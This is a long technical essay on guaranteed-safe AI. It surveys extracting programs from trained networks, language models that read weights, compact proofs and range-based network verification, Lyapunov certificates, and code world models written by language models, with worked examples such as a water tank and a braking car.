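Huang and colleagues prove that the translation is exact under one assumption. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations by an amount that depends on how spread out they are. The proof assumes that a fixed scaling factor could replace each adjustment without changing the output.

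The exact translation is far too long to read, because each route that information can take through the network is a separate variable. A transformer with one layer and four heads becomes 56 lines of code, and one with four layers of four heads becomes 16,201,616. By the same count, the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need more than 10³² lines.

The team therefore prunes the program by attaching an adjustable gate to each part and training the gates to shut off as much as possible while keeping the program's predictions close to the network's. They do this in stages, starting with large groups of parts, so they never have to write out the full program. Finally, they try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations, such as "find the same symbol" or "look one position back".

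The 16-million-line program came from a network that had learned to find the most frequent symbol in a string. Pruning reduced the program to three lines, which calculate each symbol's share of the string, use the shares as scores and predict the symbol with the highest score. The 56-line program for the same task shrank to three equivalent lines.

Another extracted program resembles a world model. The network had learned balanced strings of opening and closing brackets, written a and b, with at most four brackets open at once. If each a adds a unit of water to an initially empty four-unit tank and each b removes one, these are the strings that never overflow the tank, never remove water when it is empty, and leave it empty at the end. The program allows another a if the a's so far outnumber the b's by less than four, another b if there are more a's than b's, and the end of the string if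 the numbers are equal. A verifier could easily use such a rule.

### Which transformers have short programs

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested whether they also worked on strings of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program's output matched the network's at every scored position on at least 90% of test strings.

For eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, they found a network that generalised to longer strings, and they decompiled it. No network generalised on the other three tasks, and decompilation failed. Those tasks were copying strings with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even). For each of the eight successful tasks, they also trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting point.

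| Task | Networks that generalised (of 10) | Networks decompiled (of 10) | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Find the more frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sort a list | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copy a string with no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copy such a string in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copy a string with no repeated pair of symbols | 10 | 7 | 4 |
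| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Find the more frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Generalisation and decompilation usually occur together, but the table includes cases of each without the other. The link was also weaker for 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules).

| Outcome | Languages |
|---|---|
| Generalised and decompiled (9) | Only 1s; repetitions of 10; up to four alternating blocks of 0s and 1s; brackets up to depth 2, 4 and 12; an even number of a's; blocks of a's, b's, c's, d's and e's in that order; one d with only a's and b's before it and only b's and c's after it |
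| Generalised but not decompiled (5) | No three 0s in a row; brackets up to depth 3; a number of a's divisible by four; repetitions of abab; strings of 0s, 1s and 2s whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0 |
| Neither (3) | No odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s; even length with an even number of 1s; numbers of 0s and 1s that differ by a multiple of three |

Five networks generalised but couldn't be decompiled, in each case because a fixed scaling factor was too poor a substitute for the network's own rescaling. Network size wasn't the obstacle, since decompilation succeeded on the network for brackets up to depth 12, which had four layers and 256 numbers at each position, but failed on the one for depth 3, which had a single layer and 16 numbers.

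Generalisation and successful decompilation usually occur together. This makes sense, since a network that works on strings three times longer than any it has seen has probably learned the rule, and these rules are short. At training step 1,400, one copying network was right on 99.9% of strings of the training length but only 81% of the longest ones, and the team couldn't decompile it. By the end of training, it was right on about 99% of the longest strings, and the team could decompile it.

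A network that is highly accurate within its training range may not yield a short program. The team took six networks that were nearly perfect on strings of up to 50 symbols but poor on the longest ones. They looked for programs that had to match only the shorter strings, and still failed on three of the six. A developer could face the same problem with a network that predicts what happens on a hospital ward almost perfectly in ordinary weeks.

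Whether a program can be extracted also depends on the type of network. MIPS extracted short, correct programs for parity and binary addition from recurrent networks, while none of the transformers learned a general rule for either task.

### Ninety per cent

A 90% match is good evidence about how a network works, which is what Huang and colleagues set the threshold for, but it is too low for a safety proof. For the formal languages, a program matches the network on a string only if the two agree at every position. A program that disagreed at one position in a thousand would still match on about 90% of strings of 100 symbols. The faulty water-tank model was wrong just as rarely, and it still supported a false proof.

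Pruning could easily cause this kind of error. A part of the network that matters only when a valve is stuck affects very few test cases, so removing it shortens the program and hardly changes how well it matches the network on average. A developer could reduce the risk by adding many rare situations to the test data, but only those somebody had thought of. The alternative is to prove that the program matches the network on all inputs.

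### Networks designed for extraction

A developer who controls the training can choose a network that is easier to read. Ordinary transformers store many features in overlapping directions of the same list of numbers, which makes them hard to separate. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Discrete Transformer that keeps its variables apart. Each attention head can only copy one number from one position, and each arithmetic unit combines two numbers into a new one. The heads and units can blend several inputs at the start of training, but training gradually forces each to use specific ones.

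Extraction is then fairly simple. A program checks whether each attention head looks a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. It uses symbolic regression to find a formula for each arithmetic unit, and then works backwards from the output to assemble the code. For the parity of the last two bits, it recovered

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂,

which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise.

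The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers or bits, most of them from the MIPS benchmark, and MIPS was perfect on 21. Both methods failed at checking brackets, dividing binary numbers by three, and predicting the motion of a particle in a magnetic field, where the Discrete Transformer's program was right only 2% of the time. Unlike MIPS, the Discrete Transformer can handle continuous quantities. It produced accurate programs for five tasks that MIPS can't attempt, including modeling an object in free fall and a spring that gradually comes to rest.

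Designers can also influence which program they get. On the spring task, the network usually found the same rule that MIPS found, which uses the last two positions. When Zhang and colleagues hid those positions, the network found a different but mathematically equivalent rule that uses the position three steps back and the last two pushes. A developer might use this control to get a model written in the variables that the safety specification uses.

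Under these restrictions, each head reads from only one position, so a calculation that draws on many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. Zhang and colleagues tested only small networks and left out tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express. Nobody knows how much predictive ability a large network of this type would lose. But guaranteed-safe AI would need only the world model to have this form, not the AI that chooses the actions.

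### Language models that read weights

AI systems can now attempt to work out what another network does, as Tegmark and Omohundro suggested. In November 2026, MIT researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and write the weights of small networks directly. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested these claims and added their own experiments in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*.

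In one case, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote a Python translation of a 20,486-weight network that plays the computer game Breakout. Both models knew the game's rules and could analyse the weights with code, but they weren't allowed to run the network. Astra took about four minutes and Claude about six. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Translating the network also showed that it ignores the bricks and that four of its units predict the column where the ball will land after bouncing off the walls. This prediction is a small piece of a world model.

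But this network was never trained. Astra wrote its weights directly, and only 815 of them were nonzero. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) calls such networks "programs in network form". Decompiling one recovers a program that a model, possibly the one doing the decompiling, deliberately put there. A trained Breakout network uses nearly all its weights, most of them small, and Goworek and colleagues didn't try to turn one into code.

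They did ask Astra to describe networks they had trained to play three new games, this time without any tools. It consistently worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules. For a Whac-A-Mole game, it found all nine holes but concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action to whack it. In another game, it never noticed that a spaceship was firing the hazards the player had to avoid. It did better in one of three attempts at a shooting game, inferring with 64% confidence that "up" and "down" fire shots.

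The rules Astra missed are the game's transition function, which is what a verifier needs most. Some of them may not have been in the weights, because these networks had learned to choose moves rather than to predict what happens next, and a player can dodge hazards without knowing where they come from. A network trained to predict the game's next state would be a fairer test of extraction.

Image networks were harder still. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of networks with about 125,000 parameters, again without tools. The model made some impressive inferences, such as that one network had stopped training after about three updates. But it mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos, and labelled the output for trees "frog". It also said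 it had traced little of what happens in the middle layers. Most of Ahmed's tests are single runs, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader.

Special training helps with part of the problem. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trains a three-billion-parameter language model to predict the outputs of tiny transformers from their weights. At one point its accuracy stalled at 45% because the model had learned a shortcut that let it ignore the weights. According to Ahmed, the method eventually reached up to 99% accuracy, with ordinary code handling some of the operations. *Weight Oracles* concludes that the bottleneck is combining steps into an algorithm rather than access to the weights. Predicting a network's outputs also falls far short of writing a readable program for it.

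These abilities are improving quickly. When Goworek and colleagues asked models which game a network plays, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, gave the same answer, "Freeway," for 19 of 20 networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, identified 28 of 29 correctly. An agent that can run code and test the network may therefore soon do much better on trained networks than these experiments suggest.

### From three million weights to a frontier model

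The largest trained network that any of these experiments turned into an explicit program is Huang and colleagues' transformer, which has four layers, four heads per layer and 256 numbers at each position. The program only finds the most frequent symbol in a string. If the network follows GPT-2's usual proportions, it has about three million weights. Language models with a trillion weights, over 300,000 times as many, were already public in 2025.

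Size may not be the main obstacle, since a large network that has learned a simple rule can still be written as a short program. Language models have learned an enormous number of things, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, though they expect that parts of it might be. Researchers have already found a copying mechanism in real language models that works like one of the extracted programs.

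Extracting only part of a network could be enough for a world model. A verifier checking an insulin pump needs the language model's information about insulin, but not about French grammar. The developer would have to find the relevant parts of the network and make sure that nothing else affects the predictions. Nobody has yet extracted a program that models realistic dynamics from a language model in this way.

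Another problem is that all these methods were tested on inputs that were already meaningful variables, such as bits, symbols, particle positions or labelled squares on a board. MIPS did find some hidden variables by itself, including the carry bit and the spring's previous position, but it built them from simple numerical inputs. A network trained on camera images or medical notes first has to learn which quantities are relevant, and its representation of them may be spread over thousands of activations.

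Some knowledge may not have a short description. Song and colleagues give the example of a physicist's ability to recognise her mother. An experiment with handwritten digits gives a rough idea of the problem. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a digit-recognition network without seeing any images, and the resulting networks identified 49.6% of digits correctly. A simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit stores 7,840 numbers and gets 82.0% right. A trained network with about 26,500 weights gets 96.7% right. The more accurate descriptions were much longer than a few rules, though this doesn't prove that no short program could do as well.

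A world model predicts the next state from a given one, so it doesn't have to recognise people or objects. A developer could leave recognition to a neural network and extract only the dynamics, though the proof would then assume that the network had identified the state correctly.

Some dynamics may be as hard to capture in a short formula as faces are. A patient's response to insulin depends on meals, exercise, sleep, stress, illness and many other things, and a short formula would leave most of them out. A verifier could still use the formula if the model allowed a wide enough range around each prediction, such as 4 to 8 mmol/L around a predicted blood sugar level of 6. But the range would have to hold for every patient the pump might treat, and comparing the formula with a sample of the network's predictions can't establish that it does.

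## Can anything be proved about a network's world model?

Comparing an extracted program with its network gives a statistical estimate of how often they disagree. If the two match on all of 300,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most about one input in 100,000, which would add at most 1% to the risk over 1,000 steps. This standard is far stricter than the 90% match that Huang and colleagues required of a decompiled transformer, and the tests take little compute when the network is small. But the estimate holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the tests, and a developer who searches for a policy that passes the verifier will tend to find unusual states. If the model lists what people might do without giving probabilities, there is no distribution to test on.

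In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) measured how much such tests can miss. They looked for circuits in small image networks. A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces the network's behaviour when the other parts are switched off. The usual method removes parts one at a time and accepts each removal if the outputs still agree with the full network's on sample images. Hadad and colleagues then checked whether the agreement held for every small change to the pixels of those images. Across four datasets, it held for only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits.

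When a verifier checked each removal over the whole range of pixel changes, every circuit passed. For images from a taxiing aircraft, the verified circuits had about seven parts on average and the unverified ones about six, so the sampling method typically dropped about one part too many. Finding a verified circuit took three minutes instead of a hundredth of a second.

A proof that an explanation is true of the network can provide a guarantee that covers untested inputs. Alternatively, the world model can stay a neural network, and the verifier can analyze it directly.

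### Compact proofs

Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy, meaning the share of inputs it gets right, but most real settings have far too many inputs for this. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes a shorter proof possible. Their program uses an explanation of how the network works to compute a number from its weights. A separate mathematical argument shows that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The proof consists of that argument and a record of the program's run.

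A wrong explanation therefore produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one, because the program has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

The team trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists. They all work in much the same way. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the whole number just below it, so most of its attention goes to the largest number in the list, which it then copies to the output.

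Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows four of them.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the network works | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's calculation splits into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention also depends almost entirely on the size of each number | 2 million | 70.2% |
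| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding up errors | The same | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof relies on a theorem that a transformer of this type must give the right answer for a list if it gives the right answer for certain simpler lists. The simpler lists keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other value. For the list [7, 63, 12, 30], they include [7, 63, 7, 30] and [12, 63, 12, 30]. The computation required grows with the cube of the range of numbers and the square of the list's length, whereas the number of possible lists grows exponentially with length.

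The same scheme could apply to an extracted world model, since the theorem holds for any way of scoring the network's output. If the score is 1 when the network agrees with the extracted program and 0 otherwise, the proof gives a lower bound on the program's faithfulness to the network. It would not show whether the network or the program is right about the world.

An average of 95% is also too low for a safety proof. But these programs work through cases, so they could report which inputs they have certified, not just how many. The developer could then trust the extracted program on those inputs and allow for any outcome on the rest, as the water-tank model does once the valve has stuck. This would make the model safe to use, but if uncertified inputs came up often, no useful policy would pass verification.

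### Small errors in the worst case

The guarantees weaken because of small errors that the explanation doesn't cover. In the networks that find the largest number, the part of the attention calculation that follows the rule is about 620 times as large as the next largest part. The remainder hardly affects the network's answers, but a proof still has to bound it.

Suppose that 100 small errors, each of size 1, affect the network's score for the right answer, which would otherwise lead by 50. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and typically total about 10, so the network is almost never wrong. But a verifier that uses only the size of each error has to allow for the case where all 100 lower the score. They would then overturn the answer, so the verifier can't guarantee that the network is right.

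Something similar happened in the experiment when Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof. The attention calculation multiplies several tables of weights, and they simplified each table separately. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. In another proof, a standard way of calculating this limit gave a guarantee of 0.0003%, while a better method that took a similar amount of computation gave 63.3%.

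Some of the pessimism is avoidable. When two errors depend on the same input number, a crude proof may combine the worst case of one with the worst case of the other, even if no value of that number causes both. Keeping track of the shared number raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

However, Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the errors cancel out. In that case, no amount of interpretability would produce a compact proof. They suggest guarantees might instead cover the typical case, by assuming that errors are unrelated unless there is evidence otherwise. That would give a useful estimate, but a policy search could find exactly the states where the assumption fails.

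### Proofs about other networks

The first compact proofs covered transformers without multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the nonlinear layers that hold most of an ordinary transformer's weights. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzed an MLP of 512 neurons in a network that adds numbers as if on a 59-hour clock, so that 50 + 20 = 11. Earlier researchers had explained the rest of this kind of network but not how the MLP worked.

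Yip and colleagues found that each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over a full circle. Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k is one of a few frequencies, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Because there are known limits on how far a sum of rectangles can differ from the true area, the team could bound the MLP's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

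Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues found a symmetry that both teams had missed. In an idealised network with this symmetry, the correct answer outscores the next-best answer by the same margin for every input, so the verifier mainly has to bound how far the real network differs from the idealised one.

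For 45% of the networks, this proved an accuracy of at least 95%, three times faster than brute force. The speedup is modest, and brute force was already quick. The result is more useful for judging explanations, since both earlier ones had seemed plausible.

People wrote all these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a program could build one automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in many layers using one shared list of features. The proof moves through the network layer by layer, with the error limited by

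εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + τₗ,

where εₗ is the error after layer l, τₗ is the new error from that layer, and Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify an existing error. If each layer could double an error, ten layers could multiply it by 1,024.

In tests on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful limits for single MLP layers but none for the whole model. One cause is that several features usually affect the same neuron, while the proof treats all but the largest as error. The largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total on average. Extra training pressure raised this to 80% but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by 20%. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls scaling compact proofs to much larger models an open problem, and these results do not solve it.

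### Passing a range through a network

The alternative is to verify a network without explaining how it works. The verifier starts with a range of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain every output those inputs can produce. If every output in that range is safe, the network's output is safe for every input in the starting range.

The ranges tend to grow too wide. Suppose one neuron computes 2x, another computes x, and the network outputs the difference, which always equals x. If x is between 40 and 50, the first neuron is between 80 and 100 and the second is between 40 and 50. The simplest verifier computes a range of 30 to 60 for the difference. If the output becomes the next input, the range grows to 0 to 90, and then to −90 to 180. For a water tank 100 cm deep, the prediction would be useless after three steps.

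Better verifiers also track how each neuron depends on the input, and would get this example exactly right. They have trouble with ReLUs, which behave differently for positive and negative numbers. If the input to a ReLU could be either, the verifier must accept an approximation or examine two cases. Fifty such units can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete in general. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) says that existing verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than modern foundation models.

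Corsi and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting a robot's policy in two. A large model interprets images and instructions and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, combines this list with readings from safety sensors and chooses the action. The verifier examines only the small network and allows for every list the large model could send, so the result holds even if the large model hallucinates. Where the verifier can't certify the small network, a separate check replaces unsafe actions while the robot runs. The robots had no safety violations in the experiments.

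Like the insulin pump's hourly limit, the rules in this design need no world model. One rule, for example, forbids driving forward when an obstacle is close ahead. The approach doesn't cover harms that appear only several steps later and that no sensor reading reveals in advance.

### One layer of a language model

Verifiers can also examine parts of a language model. Researchers often interpret a layer by training a more readable network to imitate it and looking at which of that network's features are active. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that small changes in wording can greatly alter the active features. In their example, a minor paraphrase replaced features for growing a pathogen with features for workplace culture.

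Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to prove a limit on how far the readable network's output can differ from the original layer's, over a continuous set of inputs that represents many rewordings of a sentence. They did this for each layer of GPT-2 and found substantial differences, which were larger in later layers. Training the readable network with the verifier in mind reduced the proven limit for one layer by about 90%.

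Even then, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features stay among the top 20 under rewording. The original model is probably part of the reason, since swapping a single word for a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. A faithful extraction of such a model has to reproduce its sensitivity to wording.

To cover the whole model, the verifier would have to show that every possible output of one block falls within the range of inputs it has checked for the next. For the layer that Ladner and Althoff studied most closely, the checked range was about five times too small. So the guarantees apply to single layers and don't yet extend to the model's predictions.

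### Braking for an obstacle

Verification through a neural model works better when the network is small from the start. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies vehicles that a neural network controls using camera images. Verifying such a system requires a description of the images the camera could produce in each state. Nobody can write that description as a formula, so earlier researchers trained image generators to stand in for the camera.

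Those generators were large, and part of their input was random noise with no physical meaning. Akinwande and colleagues instead trained a small network that generates the image from the vehicle's state and a few physical conditions, such as lighting. A range of lighting conditions corresponds to a range of images, which the verifier can pass through the controller. Their generator uses only operations that verifiers handle well.

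They tried this on two tasks: keeping a taxiing aircraft on a runway and braking a car for a stationary obstacle. On both, the new networks reproduced unseen images more accurately than the earlier generators. The network for colour images of the road has 29,000 parameters, about 130 times fewer than the generator it replaces. It scored 0.823 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, compared with 0.489 for the generator.

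The proof for the car also needs a transition function, which engineers wrote by hand. With distance d in metres, speed v in metres per second, and a braking command u between 0 and 1, each step of a twentieth of a second follows

new d = d − 0.05v, new v = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u).

The image network, which the paper calls a world model, predicts only what the camera sees, while the equations predict what happens next.

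Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting conditions, distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the verifier first simulates many runs to check for a crash. If it finds none, it passes ranges of values forward through the image network, the controller and the equations. When these ranges grow too wide, it splits them or works backwards from the crash states.

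| Images | Verifier | Safe cells | Cells with a crash | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, older generator | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, older generator | New method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new network | New method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The method resolved over 80% of the starting conditions in the colour version, for which there were no earlier results. Nearly all the remaining cells are ones it hadn't yet analysed. The crashes don't necessarily mean the controller is bad. From 20 metres per second, even full braking takes about 25 metres, and by the same arithmetic no controller could stop in time from roughly 32% of the starting conditions.

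The computation needed for verification rises quickly with the number of state variables. The car's state has only two, so dividing each into 100 intervals makes 10,000 cells. With ten variables, there would be 10²⁰. A better controller can also be harder to verify. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced the part that estimates distance with a larger one that uses attention, the estimation error fell from 38 cm to 17 cm, but the number of cells verified within 10 GPU-hours fell from 120 to 10.

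### What the braking proof covers

The guarantee applies only to the system described by the hand-written equations and the image network. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested that network on simulated images, and no proof relates its images to those from a real camera. If glare on a wet road produces an image that the network can't generate under any of its lighting conditions, the guarantee doesn't cover that image. The colour result also applies to a simpler controller than the one in the original benchmark.

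The model is conservative in one respect. It lets the lighting change freely at every step, so the proof covers sequences of images that would never occur. But these sequences include only images the network can generate.

An auditor still can't interpret the network's 29,000 parameters, but its inputs have physical meanings, so the auditor can set a distance and a lighting level and compare the output with a photograph. This makes errors much easier to look for than in an ordinary black box, though the comparison is again a test on samples.

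### Certificates that are easy to check

Some proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that keeps falling until the system reaches its goal. In the water tank, the water level is a Lyapunov function once the pump has stopped. It falls by 5 cm per step until the tank is empty, so we know without a simulation that the tank must eventually empty.

A similar certificate can put an upper bound on the probability of an accident. For the four-state tank model under the always-on policy, let V be 0 in Working and Stopped, and 1 in Stuck and Overflow. From Working, the expected value of V rises by 0.001 in one step, the probability that the valve sticks. From the other states, it doesn't rise. Since V starts at 0, its expected value after 100 steps is at most 0.1. V is never negative and equals 1 once the tank has overflowed, so the probability of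 an overflow within 100 steps is at most 10%. The true worst-case probability in the model is about 9.4%.

Checking this certificate takes one small calculation per state. For a system with many continuous variables, finding a suitable function can be very hard, so researchers train neural networks to serve as certificates and then verify them. This suits guaranteed-safe AI well because an untrusted AI could do the search, and a wrong certificate would fail the check.

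But the check uses the world model's transition probabilities, so with the faulty tank model, the same certificate "proves" that the tank will never overflow. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* says that current methods for learning certificates and similar safeguards assume an accurate model of the safety-relevant parts of the environment, need dynamics that are fully known and differentiable, or don't scale to large domains.

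### Models with a measured error

In that paper, Florent Delgrange also wants the agent to keep estimating its world model's error as it learns. The verifier would report how well the policy meets its specification and how far the model can be trusted, updating both figures as the agent gathered data. If the safety margin became too small, the agent would have to collect more data or reject the latest change to its policy. The agent would need only a way to try actions in the environment or a simulator, not a description of the environment's dynamics.

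Delgrange builds on safe policy improvement, a method that keeps every world model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. This would help with the faulty tank model. A log of 500 steps without a stuck valve is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a sticking probability of up to 0.6% per step, so a verifier that checked the always-on policy against all such models would reject it. But "stuck" has to be among the possible states, or no model in the set will include it.

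The existing method needs a lot of data and works mainly in small environments with finitely many states. Current estimates of a learned model's error tend to be too cautious and often stop holding when the policy changes, as do the bounds for distilled policies. Delgrange presents an agenda, without experiments that show the whole loop working.

### When extraction is still necessary

Compact proofs need extraction because the explanation it produces makes them short. They could prove that a program matches a network, where otherwise the match is only measured. Verifying through a neural world model doesn't require extraction, but the network must be small and people must already know which variables describe the state. Certificates work with both extracted and neural models. Models that come with a measured error also avoid extraction, but they have to be trained differently.

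The braking study suggests a sensible way to divide the modelling. It uses explicit equations for the car's motion, because physicists know how a car slows down, and a network for the camera images, because they can't write a formula for those. In a hospital ward, patients' responses to treatment are the hard part to model. A network that predicted them well would probably need many more than two state variables, and current verifiers couldn't cover its states. Somebody would still have to extract or write a simpler, explicit model of the patients for the developer.

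## Can the world model be written instead of extracted?

Engineers wrote explicit models of the world long before anyone trained a neural network, and people's lives depend on those models every day. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. If people, or AI systems working for them, could write a model of every environment an AI acts in, nobody would need to extract one from a neural network.

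### Models written by hand

Hand-written models work best where people know or control the environment, as in aircraft controllers and particle-physics simulators. Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-written models to give the clearest view of their assumptions and of where they stop applying.

The simplest epidemic model shows both why this works and where it stops. It divides a population of N people into S who can catch the disease, I who have it, and the rest, who have recovered. Each day,

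new infections = βSI/N.

The number β combines how contagious the disease is with how often people meet. When people hear about the epidemic and stay at home, β falls, but the equation doesn't predict by how much. A modeller who has measured β for last week therefore still has to guess its value for next month. Modelling an economy involves this problem throughout, because prices, wages and investment all depend on what people expect and how they react.

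Writing a world model by hand is also slow. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a team that interviewed more than 80 professionals to build mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, which are only one part of one industry. Modeling a hospital ward or a power grid would require separate interviews.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can supply a world model in two ways, which Li and colleagues distinguish in their survey. It can predict each next state itself, or it can write a program that does the predicting. Such a program is called a code world model. For the water tank, it could be this short:

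```
def next_state(level, stuck, pump_on, sticks_now):
    if pump_on and (stuck or level < 50):
        level = level + 5
    else:
        level = max(level - 5, 0)
    return level, (stuck or sticks_now)
```

The program is deterministic. The randomness comes from its last input, `sticks_now`, which whoever runs the program sets to "true" with probability 0.001.

Once the program is written, it can make predictions without calling the language model again. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as a main reason for the approach, since calling a language model at every step is very slow. The program also has an exact meaning, and people can read and edit it.

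Two systems from 2024 established the method. WorldCoder, by Tang, Key and Ellis, writes a Python program from an agent's experience and revises the program whenever it contradicts something the agent has seen. The system in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Merler and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from a task description and about ten recorded runs. It keeps a tree of partial programs, and at each step the language model extends one, improves its predictions or fixes a bug.

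WorldCoder also favours programs in which its planner can reach a reward. This is a sensible way to explore, because the agent then checks whether the reward is there. A safety proof needs the opposite bias, towards programs in which things can go wrong.

### Ten games

The fullest test on games comes from Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, at Google DeepMind. Their method has five steps:

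1. An agent plays five games at random and records every state, move and reward.
2. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the records and the rules in plain English, and writes a program that gives the legal moves, the next state and the score.
3. The system turns every recorded move into a test of whether the program predicts what actually happened.
4. When a test fails, the language model gets the error message and tries again, up to about 500 times.
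5. A planner uses the finished program to look ahead, simulating 1,000 continuations before each move.

The team invented four of the ten games so that no code for them could have been in the training data. The method produced correct programs for the five games where players see everything, including the team's own variants of chess and tic-tac-toe. Games with hidden cards or preferences were harder, even though the recorded games revealed the hidden information.

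| Game | Tests passed on recorded games | Correct on new games | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 4 |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 23 |
| Hand of war (invented) | 100% | 98.1% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 78% | 75% | 500 |

Lehrach and colleagues blame the failure at gin rummy on its scoring, which has several stages with their own exceptions. The bargaining result is more worrying for safety, because those programs passed every test and still got one in 58 new transitions wrong.

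The errors hardly mattered for winning. The planner using the synthesised program beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played directly, in nine of the ten games, including gin rummy, where Gemini often forfeited. When the team withheld all hidden information, the program for the bargaining game passed every test of its reconstruction of past play on the recorded games, but only 67% on new ones. The agent still played about as well as before. A program can therefore help an agent win even when it is far too inaccurate for a proof.

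*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the comparison on Connect Four, where the planner won 29 games to 1. All the paper's experiments together cost about $2.

### Twenty steps without an error

A written program should also avoid the build-up of small errors that spoils long predictions. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, tested this on three small worlds: a software team's backlog, an orchard shared by several agents, and a hospital triage queue. They wrote down each world's rules, such as one new bug for every four units of unfinished maintenance. A language model with 7 billion parameters then used the rules both to write a program for each world and to predict each next state directly.

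The programs were exact in all 24 runs of twenty steps, while the direct predictions were exact in none. The direct predictions made their first mistake after about two steps in the backlog world and about 11 in the orchard. For quantities ten times larger than usual, the programs still gave the right answer, while the direct predictions were right 40% of the time. The programs also ran about 47,000 times faster.

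The gap would be narrower with a better predictor. A fine-tuned language model with the 99% per-step accuracy that Li and colleagues report for structured text worlds would predict about 82% of twenty-step runs without a mistake, if its errors were independent. The 24 runs also tested only three programs, one for each world, so they are weak evidence of how often a newly written program would be right.

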